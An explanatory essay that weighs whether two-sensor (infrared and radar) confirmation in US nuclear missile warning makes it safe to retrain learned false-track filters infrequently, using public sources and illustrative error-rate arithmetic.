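# Does Radar and Infrared Confirmation of a Nuclear Attack Make Outdated Learned Detectors Safe?

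## How two kinds of sensor confirm a missile attack, and where learned software fits

The United States watches for a nuclear missile attack with two kinds of sensor. Satellites with infrared detectors pick up the heat of a rocket engine soon after launch, and large radars on the ground then track the objects the rocket has sent into space. Under this arrangement, which American officers call dual phenomenology, an event counts as confirmed when two sensors that rely on different physical effects both report it. Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, called it "a fundamental and critical design feature" that had been in place for many years.

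Using two sensors helps because they go wrong in different ways. Sunlight off high cloud can look like a rocket plume in the infrared, but radar would not show a track climbing out of Russia and falling toward Montana. A dead rocket stage coming out of orbit gives a clear radar track, but there was no engine burn beforehand for the infrared sensor to detect.

A warning system can make two important errors. A false alarm is a report of an attack when there is none, and it could lead to a retaliatory strike on a country that has fired nothing. A miss is a real attacking missile that the system fails to report, or reports as something harmless. It takes away some of the few minutes a president has to respond.

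### One missile, thirty minutes

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) fired from a silo in central Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States. Its engines burn for roughly the first three to five minutes. The warheads then coast through space, rising above 1,000 kilometres before they fall.

The infrared satellites mainly detect missiles while their engines burn. Most are in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, where they move with the Earth's rotation and keep the same region in view. The detector registers the exhaust plume as a bright point moving against the Earth's background. From that point, the ground station determines the plume's brightness, how the brightness changes over time, where the plume originated and its heading. If two satellites view the same plume from different angles, the station can also work out its position in three dimensions.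 According to Hart and Goldwater's 1980 description, the system identified the type of rocket by comparing each new infrared signature with signatures from earlier Soviet launches, so reliance on past examples is much older than machine learning.

Once a missile's engines stop, the plume disappears and the satellites lose most of their signal. A radar can still detect the missile because it sends out radio pulses and times the echoes. This gives the missile's distance and direction and, after a series of echoes, its speed and probable point of impact. But the radar needs a clear line to the missile, which the curve of the Earth blocks early in the flight. It can detect an object at an altitude of 500 kilometres only within about 2,400 kilometres, and one at 1,000 kilometres only within about 3,400. By a rough calculation, a radar some 5,000 kilometres from the silo would first detect a missile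 on a 10,000-kilometre flight eight to ten minutes after launch. Hart and Goldwater don't give exact times, but they write that the satellites detect the attack first, then the coastal radars if submarines have also fired, and then the northern radars detect the ICBMs "several minutes later".

| Minutes after launch | The missile | The sensors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to about 5 | Engines burn | Satellites measure the plume |
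| About 5 to 8 or 10 | Warheads coast below the radars' horizon | Satellites have little left to measure, radars have nothing yet |
| From about 8 to 10 | Warheads come into radar view | Northern radars begin their tracks |
| Last minutes before 30 | Warheads descend | A radar in North Dakota tracks the end of the flight |

The burn time and the moment of radar contact in this table are estimates, and both vary with the missile and the route. In every case, though, several minutes pass before radar can confirm the infrared report.

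Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2023), in *Prove It Before You Use It*, recount how American planners came to allow at least five minutes for launching missiles in response, which leaves at most 25 minutes for detection, assessment, the call to the president and the decision. If radar contact comes at minute nine, about 16 minutes remain to compare the two sensors and act on the comparison. A missile launched from a submarine near the coast would leave less time.

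### The satellites and radars of 2026

Albon (2026), in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, reports that the US Space Force retired the last two Defense Support Program satellites in September 2026, after an exercise early that month, and sent them to a graveyard orbit. The program, which launched its first satellite in 1970, was the oldest part of the satellite warning system.

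The Space-Based Infrared System, or SBIRS, continues this work. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Space-Based Infrared System* lists six satellites in geosynchronous orbit and four sensors, two active and two in reserve, on host satellites whose long elliptical orbits let them cover the far north. The scanning sensor on the geosynchronous satellites is three times as sensitive as the retired series and scans each spot twice as often. Payload problems delayed the successor programme's first satellite from fiscal year 2025 to fiscal year 2026, and in its 2027 budget request the Space Force announced plans to cancel the polar part of the programme.

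The Pentagon's Space Development Agency is building a constellation of at least 300 to 500 satellites in low orbit, according to a passage from government auditors in The Cipher Brief's *Inside the $35 Billion Plan to Track Hypersonic Missiles from Space*. The auditors' own report, GAO's *Missile Warning Satellites* (2026), urges the agency to be more realistic about the risks to delivery. A smaller constellation is also planned for medium orbit. Its first batch is due to launch in late 2026, and deliveries of the next ten satellites are due to begin in fiscal year 2029, according to Collins (2026) in *BAE Systems-Made Missile Tracking Satellites for Space Force Pass Preliminary Design Review*. Each constellation will supply software with data from a new kind of viewpoint.

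The radars are older and change more slowly. In 2011 they were the early warning radars at Clear in Alaska and Cape Cod in Massachusetts; the upgraded ones at Thule in Greenland, Beale in California and Fylingdales in England; and the North Dakota radar. Some of this equipment dates from the late 1970s and early 1980s and has since been upgraded, according to CSIS's *Sensors and Command and Control*. The newest addition is the Long Range Discrimination Radar at Clear, which the Space Force's Combat Forces Command accepted for missile warning in December 2025. It is meant to tell lethal objects from harmless ones when many are in view at once.

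### Detection, discrimination, notification

The fullest public account of how reports move from these sensors to the president comes from Strategic Instruction 534-16, a September 2011 document from US Strategic Command, which is responsible for the country's nuclear forces. The Nautilus Institute, a research organisation, obtained a redacted copy in 2018 through a freedom-of-information request. Its director, Hayes (2026), explains the contents at length in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* ("NUDET" stands for nuclear detonation). The instruction's basic vocabulary is still the best available, but Hayes warns that later orders may have superseded the document, and reporting lines have certainly changed. Under a directive from Space Operations Command (2022), the warning units send their data to the missile warning centres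 of US Space Command and to NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that assesses attacks on North America.

Strategic Command divides warning into three roles. Detection means identifying a real event, such as a missile launch, against noise from aurora, solar glare, interference and known satellites. Discrimination means separating threatening events from the rest by characteristics such as place of launch and direction of flight. Notification means sending the result to command centres. The command acknowledges that in each role the rate of anomalous reports varies with the performance it requires, and that no setting reduces the rate to zero.

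The command defines warning coverage as the system's ability to detect launches from land and from submarines with both infrared and radar sensors, which it calls dual-phenomenology detection. The infrared and radar networks each receive a colour, which is red if the network covers less than 25 percent of the threat area, yellow if it covers 25 to 74.9 percent, and green if it covers 75 percent or more. Warning coverage depends on both colours, so a region with good infrared coverage but no radar coverage is not fully covered.

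By this definition, the colours measure area, not whether a sensor's software would recognise what flies through it. A radar network whose classification software was ten years behind the missiles would still rate green, as long as the radars worked and pointed the right way.

Theatre warning protects troops and bases within a region from shorter-range missiles. These missiles' flight times are so short that commanders prefer the fastest report to the most certain one and accept more false reports as a result. They call this "assured" warning, whereas strategic warning is supposed to be unambiguous. SBIRS feeds both, and the two systems share ground stations and other components, so changes made for one kind of warning can affect the other.

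### What a report from one sensor is worth

Much of the later argument depends on what happens when only one sensor reports an attack. A strict both-must-agree rule would count nothing as an attack until infrared and radar had each reported it, while an either-suffices rule would let one sensor alone raise the alarm. American practice follows neither rule in pure form.

The warning process is designed to start on one sensor, because the satellites can detect a launch before the radars can. At the time of Hart and Goldwater's report, an ambiguous detection led to a missile display conference, a call among the duty officers of four command posts. In 1979 the command posts held 78 such conferences on detections that might have threatened North America. If the NORAD commander thought a threat possible, a threat assessment conference followed, which brought in more senior people, such as the chairman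 of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and began steps to protect forces. One sensor could be enough to trigger this second conference, as happened in October 1979, when a radar in Oregon misidentified a falling rocket body as a submarine-launched missile.

*Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's public handbook on nuclear matters, describes current attack assessment as a combination of sensor data and the NORAD commander's judgement of whether the data are valid. It states that two independent sources based on different physical principles help to "ensure the highest possible assessment credibility". One source presumably gives less credibility, though the handbook does not specify how much less. According to Falcone and colleagues, the White House receives an alert when sensor data show a threat with medium or high confidence, so the alert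 does not have to wait for high confidence.

Officers give a single-sensor report lower confidence but do not ignore it, and it can prompt substantial action before the second sensor has had a chance to confirm it. The second sensor's data then raises or lowers their confidence that an attack is under way. This protects less against false alarms than requiring both sensors to agree, but it makes a real attack less likely to be missed, because the president can still be alerted to a missile that only one sensor detects.

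### A learned filter for infrared tracks

The Space Force has been trying to add learned detectors to this chain. These are programs that engineers train on examples to identify whether a sensor track is a missile, what type of missile it is, or whether it is a threat. A track is a series of detections that the processing software has joined into one moving object, and a false track is one not caused by a missile. The best documented American case is False Track Reduction using Machine Learning, a project for the SBIRS satellites.

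Sodders (2023) gives the official account in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development*. Space Force staff track more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. A team led by Anita McCorvey, who directs sustainment of the satellites, proposed training software on the system's own operational logs. The algorithms use dozens of features of each track, including motion, speed and altitude, to classify the event as real or false in real time. The proposal won $3 million in an internal competition, toward a total project budget of $5.4 million. In a proof of concept on more than 100,000 real and false tracks, the team found that the software could remove 80 percent of the false ones without discarding any real event. The contractor, Northrop Grumman, reports a 70 percent reduction on its web page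 *Ground Systems*.

The most important finding for safety is that no real event was lost, but its strength depends on how many of the 100,000 tracks were real, which Sodders does not say. If the sample had the same mix as daily operations, about 83 were real. Zero losses in 83 trials would still be compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true loss rate as high as about 3.5 percent. The team may well have used many more real tracks. Either way, the tracks came from the archive, so the test measured performance on missiles that the satellites had already observed.

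If 6,500 events are recorded a month and 1,200 are false for each real one, as published, only about five a month are real. Hayes, relying on an online video, gives six to 20 missiles in a quiet shift at Buckley Space Force Base in Colorado, where the satellites' operators work. At two shifts a day, that would be 360 to 1,200 missiles a month, some 70 to 220 times as many. The two figures probably measure different things. The 6,500 may be what people review after earlier software has removed most of the noise, while the 1,200 may refer to raw tracks. "Real events" may cover only some classes of missile, or count a salvo as one event, while the video's figure includes every rocket in a regional war. The figures also come from different years. Until somebody publishes the definitions, the ratio is a poor basis for estimating how many real missiles such a filter would handle.

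Accounts also differ on what happens to a track that the software judges false. Sodders writes of operators being shown fewer false events, which suggests that the software removes tracks from view. John Stengel, who ran the work at Northrop Grumman, told C4ISRNET that a track that doesn't look like a real missile would still go to the operator, who would decide. An operator who sees the track can overrule the software if it is wrong, but wouldn't know about the error if the software had removed the track.

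It is unclear whether any of this is in use. The Space Force planned to accept the software for operations by March 2025, and Reim, in *New Northrop Algorithms To Reduce SBIRS False Missile Tracks By 80%*, also gave 2025 as the date of its first operational use, on data from the geosynchronous satellites. The Space Force does not appear to have announced that this happened. Its Space Operations Command did announce a larger change in September 2025, when a squadron at Buckley accepted new data-processing software as part of FORGE, a ground system that is to serve both SBIRS and its successors. It is not publicly known whether the false-track filter is part of FORGE.

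There is less evidence about whether the radars use learned software. Combat Forces Command says the new radar in Alaska has "proven ballistic missile defense algorithms", which sounds like conventional code. Learned detectors behind both kinds of sensor are therefore more a possibility to plan for than a description of the present system.

### How a detector goes out of date

A learned detector is outdated, or stale, when its training data no longer match what its sensor picks up. Machine-learning researchers call this mismatch distribution shift. It can happen while the software runs exactly as it did when it was approved, because the conditions the sensor observes can change.

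The missile may have changed. A new engine, a faster-burning fuel or a manoeuvring warhead can produce a track unlike any in the archive. Falcone and colleagues give the example of a system trained too closely on known Russian and Chinese missiles that misclassifies a new North Korean one. Real launches are rare, so engineers fill the gaps with simulations, but a simulation of a foreign missile can be no more accurate than the intelligence behind it. When a country modifies a weapon or builds a new one, Stengel said, the developers have to add it to the training scenarios. Until they do, the main danger is missing a real missile, because software that has learned to discard objects that do not look like missiles may discard an unfamiliar one.

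Or the background may have changed while the missiles stayed the same. More sensitive satellites register more faint sources of heat, and Stengel expects false tracks to multiply for that reason. A war fills the view with rockets, flares and burning depots. Even moving a sensor can change the background. When Hart and Goldwater wrote, the command posts held routine conferences whenever a change in a sensor's position or configuration might produce unusual data. The main danger in these cases is false alarms, because the software never learned that the new sources are harmless. But if someone then tightens a filter to suppress them, it can begin to lose real missiles as well.

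The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit wrote in a solicitation that existing tools struggle to "keep threat models current" and asked for software that continuously updates its picture of threats (Military Times, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, 2026). But each update to warning software must go through testing and a trial period before anyone may rely on it, so frequent updates require frequent trials.

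Dual phenomenology seems to offer a way to avoid that burden. A new engine that confuses an infrared detector does not obviously change the warhead's radar echo, and a strange warhead shape that confuses the radar does not change the plume. If a warning fails only when both sensors are wrong about the same missile, perhaps each detector can safely be some years out of date.

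## The case for retraining slowly behind two-sensor confirmation

The argument for retraining learned detectors less often combines premises held by American commands and several analysts of nuclear warning, though none of those named below applies them to retraining. The strongest form of the argument follows.

1. The worst error a nuclear warning system can make is a false alarm, because it could start a nuclear war.
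2. Officers treat an attack as confirmed only when infrared satellites and radar both report it, so a false alarm has to get past both detectors.
3. The things that produce false signals in an infrared sensor differ from those that produce them in a radar, so the two detectors will seldom be wrong together.
4. Every change to warning software can introduce new errors, and retraining changes a learned detector in ways that its engineers cannot fully inspect.
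5. Therefore a stable detector whose faults the operators know, with a second sensor behind it, is safer than a detector that engineers change often.

Someone who accepts this argument would still fix known faults and retrain the detectors, but perhaps every few years instead of whenever a foreign missile changes.

### Why a false alarm counts as the worst error

The usual reason for launching on warning is that some nuclear forces may have to launch before incoming warheads destroy them. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Lin, 2025) points out that a country that launches on a false warning starts a nuclear war by mistake. If the United States missed a real attack, it could lose its missile silos but probably not its ability to retaliate, because analysts generally expect submarines at sea to survive a first strike.

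Strategic Command's 2011 instruction, which Hayes quotes, says that "there is little room for error" in strategic missile warning. For theatre warning, it classes a missed launch as a "mission failure", but for a false report it requires operators to send a cancellation and correct the report by voice. The first premise therefore applies only to strategic warning.

Other countries may rank the errors differently. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) cites an analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on artificial intelligence. The Chinese writers worried mainly about missed attacks, unlike American military analysts. China has long kept a small nuclear force and worried about whether it would survive a first strike, so a missed attack would harm it more.

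### How firmly the second sensor stands in the way

Richter and Tom write that American practice requires two different sources to confirm an incoming ballistic missile before a retaliatory launch. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller, 2021) reports that NORAD analysts check a satellite detection against radar and the calculated trajectory. If they judge the threat to be an error, the notification goes no further.

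Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, state the rule more strictly, writing that the American system triggers an alert only when at least two independent sensor systems detect a threat. That is hard to reconcile with the conferences that officers have called on a single sensor's report. It also conflicts with Hays (2026), who writes in *On the Precipice* that signals from the SBIRS satellites alone "might be sufficient to wake the President". (Peter Hays, a space policy specialist, is not Peter Hayes of the Nautilus Institute.) Some of these accounts probably describe the first alert and others the later confirmation.

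Nobody outside government can tell how binding that second step is. Hays explains that the United States deliberately leaves it unclear whether it would launch on warning, after the first detonations, or later. The most defensible version of the premise is that officers would not report an attack as confirmed with high confidence if the radars should have detected it but had not.

### The arithmetic if errors are independent

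The real error rates are not public, so the figures here are illustrative. Suppose the infrared and radar detectors each wrongly confirm 1 in 1,000 harmless events as an attack, and that their errors are independent. Independence means that a mistake by one makes a mistake by the other no more likely. The chance that both wrongly confirm the same event is then 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in a million. Now suppose the infrared detector becomes so outdated that it errs 50 times as often, on 5 percent of harmless events.

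| Detectors | Infrared error rate | Radar error rate | Both wrong on the same event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both current | 0.1% | 0.1% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Infrared stale | 5% | 0.1% | 5 in 100,000 |
| Both stale | 5% | 5% | 1 in 400 |

With a stale infrared detector, the pair wrongly confirms 5 harmless events in 100,000, while that detector alone would wrongly confirm 5,000. The most persuasive comparison for slow retraining is with a single current detector, which would wrongly confirm 100, twenty times as many as the pair.

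The advantage disappears if engineers neglect both detectors. Two detectors that each err on 5 percent of harmless events would both give a false alarm on 1 in 400, which is worse than a single up-to-date detector. If both decline equally, the pair does worse than the single detector once each one's error rate exceeds about 3.2 percent.

Even if only one detector is stale, joint errors become 50 times as frequent. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many events the two detectors process. The Space Force has published a figure of 6,500 potential missile events a month, or 78,000 a year. With a joint error rate of 1 in a million, the pair would falsely confirm an attack about once in 13 years. With one detector stale, the rate would rise to 5 in 100,000 and the pair would falsely confirm an attack about four times a year, which no government could accept. A defender of slow retraining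 would reply that the radar's error rate on these events must be far below 1 in 1,000, because most of them are probably flashes of heat that give a radar nothing to track.

That reply depends on how the radar behaves on the particular events that mislead the infrared detector. The general formula is:

P(both wrong) = P(infrared wrong) × P(radar wrong, given that infrared is wrong)

The independence assumption sets the last term equal to the radar's ordinary error rate, here 1 in 1,000. If the radar instead erred on 1 in 10 of the events that mislead a stale infrared detector, the pair would wrongly confirm 5 harmless events in 1,000, a hundred times the figure in the table and five times the rate of one current detector alone. Testers who measured only the radar's average error rate wouldn't notice the problem.

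### Separate causes of false signals

The physical case for independence is strong. An infrared satellite detects heat and light from below, and many things besides missiles produce both. Water vapour absorbs some of the wavelengths the satellite detects, which hides much of the ground and the low cloud. High cloud lies above most of the vapour, so sunlight it reflects can reach the detector and look like a missile plume, particularly when the angle between Sun, cloud and satellite changes quickly. Forest fires and gas flares are hot enough to register but stay in one place, while an exploding ammunition depot flashes and fades. Hayes adds jet afterburners, which are both hot and moving.

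A radar detects none of this heat, and its false signals come from other sources. During an aurora, charged particles ionise the atmosphere roughly 100 kilometres up, and the ionised gas can scatter radio waves back to the northern radars. Satellites and spent rocket stages return real echoes, as warheads do, so operators have to match each track against a catalogue of known orbits. Unwanted echoes, which radar engineers call clutter, also come from sources such as the ground and the short-lived trails of meteors. Other transmitters can also interfere with reception.

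Strategic Command's list of noise sources does not match them to sensors, so this division is based on the physics. A solar storm can affect both sensors: it strengthens the aurora, which causes radar echoes, and can send charged particles into a satellite's infrared detector, where they leave false bright spots. But the echoes and the spots would be unlikely to indicate the same missile on the same path.

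Because the causes differ, a false alarm in both sensors would usually require two unrelated events to coincide. Suppose, again only for illustration, that each sensor produces ten false attack reports a year at random times, and that officers accept a radar report as confirmation if it comes within 20 minutes after the infrared one. Such a coincidence would happen about once in 260 years, or about once in five years if a stale infrared detector produced 500 false reports a year. The radar track must also lead back to the place and time of the supposed launch. If only 1 in 100 false tracks did so, radar would falsely confirm the stale detector's reports less than once in 500 years.

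This protection exists only while officers can tell which sensor reported what. Richter and Tom attribute the value of dual phenomenology to "two physically distinct systems with independent assessment chains", and Hays wants any software that combines sensor data to keep each sensor's indication separate. Different physics makes the raw signals independent, but two learned detectors may not judge those signals independently.

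### What a software change can cost

Strategic Command's instruction protects the warning system partly by restricting changes to it. Hayes quotes its requirement for "strict control" of architectures and procedures, which review boards and configuration control boards enforce. The infrared satellites are also certified, through what Hays describes as a rigorous process to ensure that a system performs exactly as intended and introduces no ambiguity, error or vulnerability into nuclear command. He does not discuss retraining, but retraining gives a detector new parameters, so it is no longer quite the detector that was certified.

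Retraining is also harder to check than an ordinary software change. An engineer can read a change to conventional code line by line. Lin notes that an advanced learned system stores its knowledge in a vast set of numbers, from which people generally cannot recover understandable rules. Retraining can alter many of those numbers at once. A detector retrained to recognise a new missile may start to accept a cloud reflection it used to reject, and its engineers will catch this before the detector is in use only if their tests include a similar reflection. Hruby and Miller judged in 2021 that methods for testing and validating AI systems were still at a very early stage.

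They also warn of data poisoning, in which an adversary plants training examples that cause a model to make mistakes. This is often hard to detect until the model errs, and each retraining on new data gives an adversary another chance to do it. Retraining also has to rely on simulations when nobody has recorded a new missile's launch, so an update made in response to that missile could rest on guesses about it.

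But Hruby and Miller might not welcome the conclusion. They warn that learned systems can fail catastrophically in situations outside their training, and they want continuous validation after deployment. Engineers could test a detector continuously and still retrain it slowly, but they would have to decide how long to leave a fault in place after finding it.

### Judging the two detectors as one system

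An essay in War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, offers grounds for tolerating a weak component. It proposes assessing the safety of nuclear command as a whole system, as civil nuclear regulation does. This means estimating the likelihood of an accidental launch with a particular combination of AI and non-AI subsystems, and keeping it below an acceptable threshold. Under this approach, an infrared detector with a 5 percent error rate could be acceptable if the radar and the officers brought the risk for the whole system low enough. But someone would have to estimate how often both sensors are wrong at once, and real cases are too rare to provide that estimate.

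Lin proposes six conditions that make a use of AI in nuclear systems less risky, and learned detectors behind two-sensor confirmation meet some of them. A safeguard independent of the AI can catch its errors, and the rest of the system could keep working if one detector failed. Analysts can also usually establish afterwards whether a missile flew, so they can check the detectors' output against what happened. But the stakes are extremely high, people have only minutes to review the output, and commercial software offers no close equivalent. Lin does not think these conditions can be combined into a single score. The conditions support using a second sensor more clearly than they support leaving the first one out of date.

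### A narrower claim about false alarms only

The benefits calculated above all concern false alarms. Radar can stop a false infrared report from being confirmed as an attack, but it cannot make the infrared detector recognise a missile it has missed. One can still argue, more narrowly, that confirmation justifies slower retraining against false alarms but no delay in training detectors on new missiles.

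Daily operations partly support this narrower claim. Harmless events are plentiful, so operators can soon tell when a detector has begun to mistake too many of them for missiles. Over 3,000 harmless events, an error rate of 0.1 percent would produce about three mistakes, while a rate of 5 percent would produce about 150. Engineers could therefore retrain when the error rate rises, instead of on a fixed date, and rely on the radar in the meantime. Operators get no such warning about a new missile, because the logs contain no example of it until someone launches one.

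The narrower claim would be awkward to put into practice. If one set of parameters governs both kinds of error, engineers can't freeze how the detector classifies clouds while training it to recognise a new engine. Each update for a new missile may therefore change the false-alarm rate as well. Confirmation could then be a reason to retrain faster, since engineers might release the update early, accept that the detector will mistake a few more fires for launches, and rely on the radar to reject them.

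## The case that confirmation does not excuse an outdated detector

An unfamiliar missile mainly causes a detector to miss an attack, and a second sensor helps far less with misses than with false alarms. If officers require both sensors to agree, misses become more common. Those who want up-to-date detectors for both sensors also argue that software can discard a track before anyone compares the sensors' results, and that a foreign government decides when its new missile first appears.

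### Agreement adds the misses together

Suppose the infrared and radar detectors each miss 1 percent of known missiles, and their misses are independent. Under a both-must-agree rule, officers confirm a missile only if neither detector misses it. With miss rates m₁ and m₂, the chance that they fail to confirm it is:

P(unconfirmed) = 1 − (1 − m₁)(1 − m₂) = m₁ + m₂ − m₁m₂

When both detectors must confirm an attack, a missile escapes if either one misses it. If each independently misses 1 percent of missiles, the chance of escape is 1.99 percent, almost the sum of the two miss rates. If either detector's alarm is enough, a missile escapes only when both miss it. That chance is the product of the miss rates, m₁m₂, or 1 in 10,000 here. Now suppose a new missile enters service, and a detector trained on older types misses it 30 percent of the time.

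| Detectors | Missed if both must agree | Missed if either suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Both current | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| One stale, one current | 30.7% | 0.3% |
| Both stale | 51% | 9% |

In the earlier example, a current radar cut a stale infrared detector's false alarms from 5,000 to 5 per 100,000 harmless events. Here, under the same rule, the radar recovers none of the missiles that the infrared detector misses, and its own misses add 0.7 percentage points to the miss rate. If two stale detectors tended to miss the same missiles, the figures in the bottom row would move towards 30 percent under both rules.

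The risk also depends on what "30 percent" means. If the detector misses three in ten missiles of the new type at random, officers will almost certainly be able to confirm at least one missile in a salvo. With ten missiles and one outdated detector, the chance that they confirm none is about 7 in a million. But missiles of one type have the same engine and fly in much the same way, so software that misclassifies one will probably misclassify the rest. Thirty percent may then be the chance that the detector fails on the whole type, in which case a larger salvo would not make confirmation more likely.

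A similar problem has arisen with the sensors on GPS satellites that detect nuclear explosions. In *Bolt Out of the Blue*, published in War on the Rocks, Frank Nuño, a naval officer, and Vaughn Standley, who managed research on these sensors, explain that ground software is less likely to report an explosion if it requires several sensors to agree. Insiders call this "the silent sensor syndrome". Nuño and Standley attribute it partly to suppliers who help design the system and profit when it needs more sensors. They give no detection rates, and an explosion is easier to recognise than a new missile, but their reasoning matches the arithmetic above.

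### Delay and doubt in place of silence

American officers don't apply the strict rule, so the chance that the president hears nothing is closer to the 0.3 percent in the right-hand column than to 30.7 percent. The difference between the columns is the share of new missiles that only one sensor reports, which is 30.4 percent with one stale detector and 42 percent with two.

Officers then lose either time or confirmation, depending on which detector is out of date. If the infrared detector misses the missile, the first alert comes from radar, perhaps nine minutes after launch instead of one or two. That delay uses up seven or eight of the 25 minutes that planners allow for everything before the launch sequence. If the radar detector misses it, officers still get the early alert but wait for a confirmation that never comes. Hayes includes the time needed to obtain dual phenomenology among the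 criteria behind Strategic Command's performance measures, although the released text omits the measures themselves.

The absence of a report also counts as evidence. Suppose a radar reports a missile but the infrared satellites report nothing, and officers judge from the radar data alone that a real missile and a harmless object are equally likely. If the infrared detector misses only 1 percent of missiles, its silence should lower the estimated probability of a real missile from 50 percent to about 1 percent. If it misses 30 percent of missiles of this type, the estimate should fall only to about 23 percent. Officers who didn't know that their detector was out of date would dismiss a report that deserved serious attention. They could readily explain it as a falling rocket stage, which gives a radar track with no engine burn before it.

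People easily accept a harmless explanation for a warning when an attack seems unlikely. On 7 December 1941, as War on the Rocks recounts, two privates at a radar in Hawaii detected at least 50 aircraft 137 miles away. They checked their equipment for faults, found none and reported the echo. Headquarters told them that the aircraft were friendly B-17s. The radar had detected the Japanese aircraft that were about to attack Pearl Harbor, but headquarters mistook them for friendly ones.

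An outdated detector can also recognise a missile but misclassify it. In an instruction to its theatre warning units, which Hayes quotes, Strategic Command treats this "mistyping" as a separate reporting error because the missile's type prompts particular actions at higher levels. If a new long-range missile burned like a regional one, the first report might go to the wrong people, and officers would lose time correcting it.

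### A track that disappears before the comparison

This assumes that each sensor's report reaches the people who compare them. The learned filter for SBIRS, False Track Reduction, might keep a report from reaching them. According to Reim, the filter is in the satellites' ground stations. In the arrangement Hayes describes, the main ground station combines the satellites' data into event reports and sends them to the warning centres. If the software deletes a track at the station, that track never becomes a report, so no officer can compare it with a radar track eight minutes later.

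The Space Force's account, given by Sodders, suggests that the filter deletes events it judges false. McCorvey, whose team proposed the filter, wanted to cut what an operator has to read until only the final decision remains. An 80 percent reduction would leave about 240 false events for each real one, instead of 1,200. But if the filter mistakenly deleted a new missile's track, officers would see the same empty screen as if there had been no plume, and infrared coverage would still be rated green. Engineers could limit the damage by storing deleted tracks and searching them whenever a radar reports an object, but Sodders doesn't mention this step.

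Stengel told C4ISRNET that operators still see doubtful tracks. If so, they can still compare those tracks with radar, but only if they pay attention to them. That would be difficult because, for each real event, the software would mark about 960 false ones as doubtful. Even if it also marked 3.5 percent of real missiles as doubtful, only about one doubtful track in 27,000 would be real.

Falcone and colleagues warn of automation bias, in which operators who see software correctly report "no attack" again and again come to believe it is more accurate than it is. They imagine a sergeant in 2028 who has less than two minutes to assess an alert and no access to the raw data. An operator in that position could do little with a doubtful track except trust the label.

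The two accounts may describe the same product at different stages, or a screen that keeps doubtful tracks in a secondary list. If the software does delete tracks and wrongly deletes a new missile's, the mistake goes uncorrected unless the radar finds the missile on its own.

### What zero losses can prove

The Space Force's proof of concept, with no losses among an estimated 83 real tracks, is still the best public evidence for the filter's safety. The upper limit on the true loss rate, p, is the value at which 83 successes in a row would be a 1-in-20 fluke:

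(1 − p)⁸³ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3.5 percent

A common shortcut, dividing three by the number of trials, gives 3.6 percent. Testers would need 299 real tracks with no losses to rule out a loss rate above 1 percent with the same confidence, and about 3,000 to rule out a rate above 0.1 percent.

More tracks from the archive would still reveal little about a new missile. The calculation treats the 83 tracks as a random sample of the missiles the filter will process, but the archive has no tracks from missiles that have never been launched. The test therefore sets no upper limit on the loss rate for those missiles.

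A few test flights would reduce this uncertainty only slowly. If the satellites recorded three flights of a new missile and the filter kept all three, the loss rate could still be as high as 63 percent by the same formula. If it kept all of ten flights, the rate could be as high as 26 percent. A filter that lost 30 percent of the new type would keep all three flights about one time in three.

### A government chooses when to reveal a missile

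Fires and cloud reflections occur whether or not a detector is current, but a government can choose when a missile first appears, and it knows which of its missiles have never flown in view of American satellites. The miss rate on the day an attacker chooses therefore matters more than the average miss rate over a year.

This advantage is limited because a country would take a great risk by starting a nuclear war with missiles it had never tested, so satellites will usually have recorded some flights. But the country can test from a different site, over a shorter range or on a steeper path than it would use in an attack. The recordings are also useful only once engineers have trained the detector on them.

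Falcone and colleagues expect that a major nuclear power would be the most likely to hide incoming missiles by feeding false data to warning computers, because this would leave Washington less time to decide. A missile that the detector doesn't recognise could have the same effect without any intrusion into the computers. An adversary could also provoke false alarms before an attack. War on the Rocks warns that operators would hesitate to declare an emergency after several false alarms. Engineers might also respond by tightening the filter, which would make it more likely to discard a real missile.

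The filter's developer wants current training data. Stengel told C4ISRNET that new weapons have to be added to the training scenarios, but he did not say how soon, or whether radar confirmation would allow a delay. His company also has a commercial interest in updates. Still, he said the filter needs the update to recognize a new weapon, which is hard to reconcile with leaving that weapon out of the training data for several years.

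The Defense Innovation Unit complained about outdated threat models in a September 2026 call reported by Military Times, which is consistent with this view. The call covers space and missile threats in general, so it is not evidence that the detectors behind strategic warning are out of date. FORGE does serve strategic warning, and DefenseScoop (2025) quotes a promise to keep developing its software so that the system is "keeping pace with the enemy".

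Newer training data can solve only part of the problem. The Cipher Brief quotes government auditors as saying that new hypersonic weapons "are not easily detected, identified, or tracked" by current satellites. Retraining might help with identification, but if a satellite never registers a missile's heat, even an up-to-date detector would miss it, and the remedy is a better sensor.

### Whether a miss does less harm than a false alarm

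Defenders of slow retraining can accept most of this and still hold their first premise, that a false alarm is the worse error because American forces could retaliate after a missed attack. Falcone and colleagues write that both failing to respond to a real attack and responding irreversibly to a false one should be avoided, and they do not rank the two. But they also cite simulations from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which hundreds of American silo-based missiles would probably survive a first strike.

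Official policy gives the reply some support. The Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024) says the country can launch during an attack but "does not depend on a launch-under-attack policy" for a credible response. It adds that the president has directed the department to keep reducing any pressure to launch under attack. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that no rule obliges a president to launch when sensors report incoming missiles. If both detectors missed an attack, sensors that detect nuclear explosions could still confirm it, but only after the first warheads had exploded.

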